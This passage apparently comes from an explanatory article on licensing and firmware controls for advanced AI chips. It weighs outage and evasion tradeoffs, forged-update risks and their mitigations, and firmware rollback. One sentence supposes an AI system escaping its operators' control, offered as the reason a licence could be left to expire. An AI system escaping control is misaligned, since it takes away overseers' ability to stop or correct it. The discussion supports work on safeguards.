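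None of this would let anyone switch off a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose that power next year, in a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced processors. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

The authorities could refuse to renew a data centre's licence if, for example, an AI system there had escaped its operators' control. The chips would stop when the licence expired, even if nobody there would or could turn them off. But if chips stopped whenever they couldn't reach the licensing server, an outage there could halt every AI service that used them. If they kept running, a smuggler could evade the licensing by disconnecting them. A 30-day licence would leave time to repair an outage, but it would also leave a dangerous system running for up to 30 days.

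An attacker who could send false firmware updates or sign false licences might disable many companies' chips at once, or keep chips running that the authorities wanted to stop. Chipmakers could reduce this danger by requiring several people in different organisations to sign each update, as The Update Framework allows, and by publishing the firmware's source so that outsiders could rebuild it. They could also build the check into the hardware, where updates can't alter it, but then they couldn't use an update to fix a flaw in it.

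Rolling back firmware presents a similar conflict. A smuggler could defeat a location check in firmware by installing an older version that lacked it, so the chip would have to reject old versions. But then a legitimate operator who received a faulty update could not return to the version that worked, and would have to wait for the maker to send another update.
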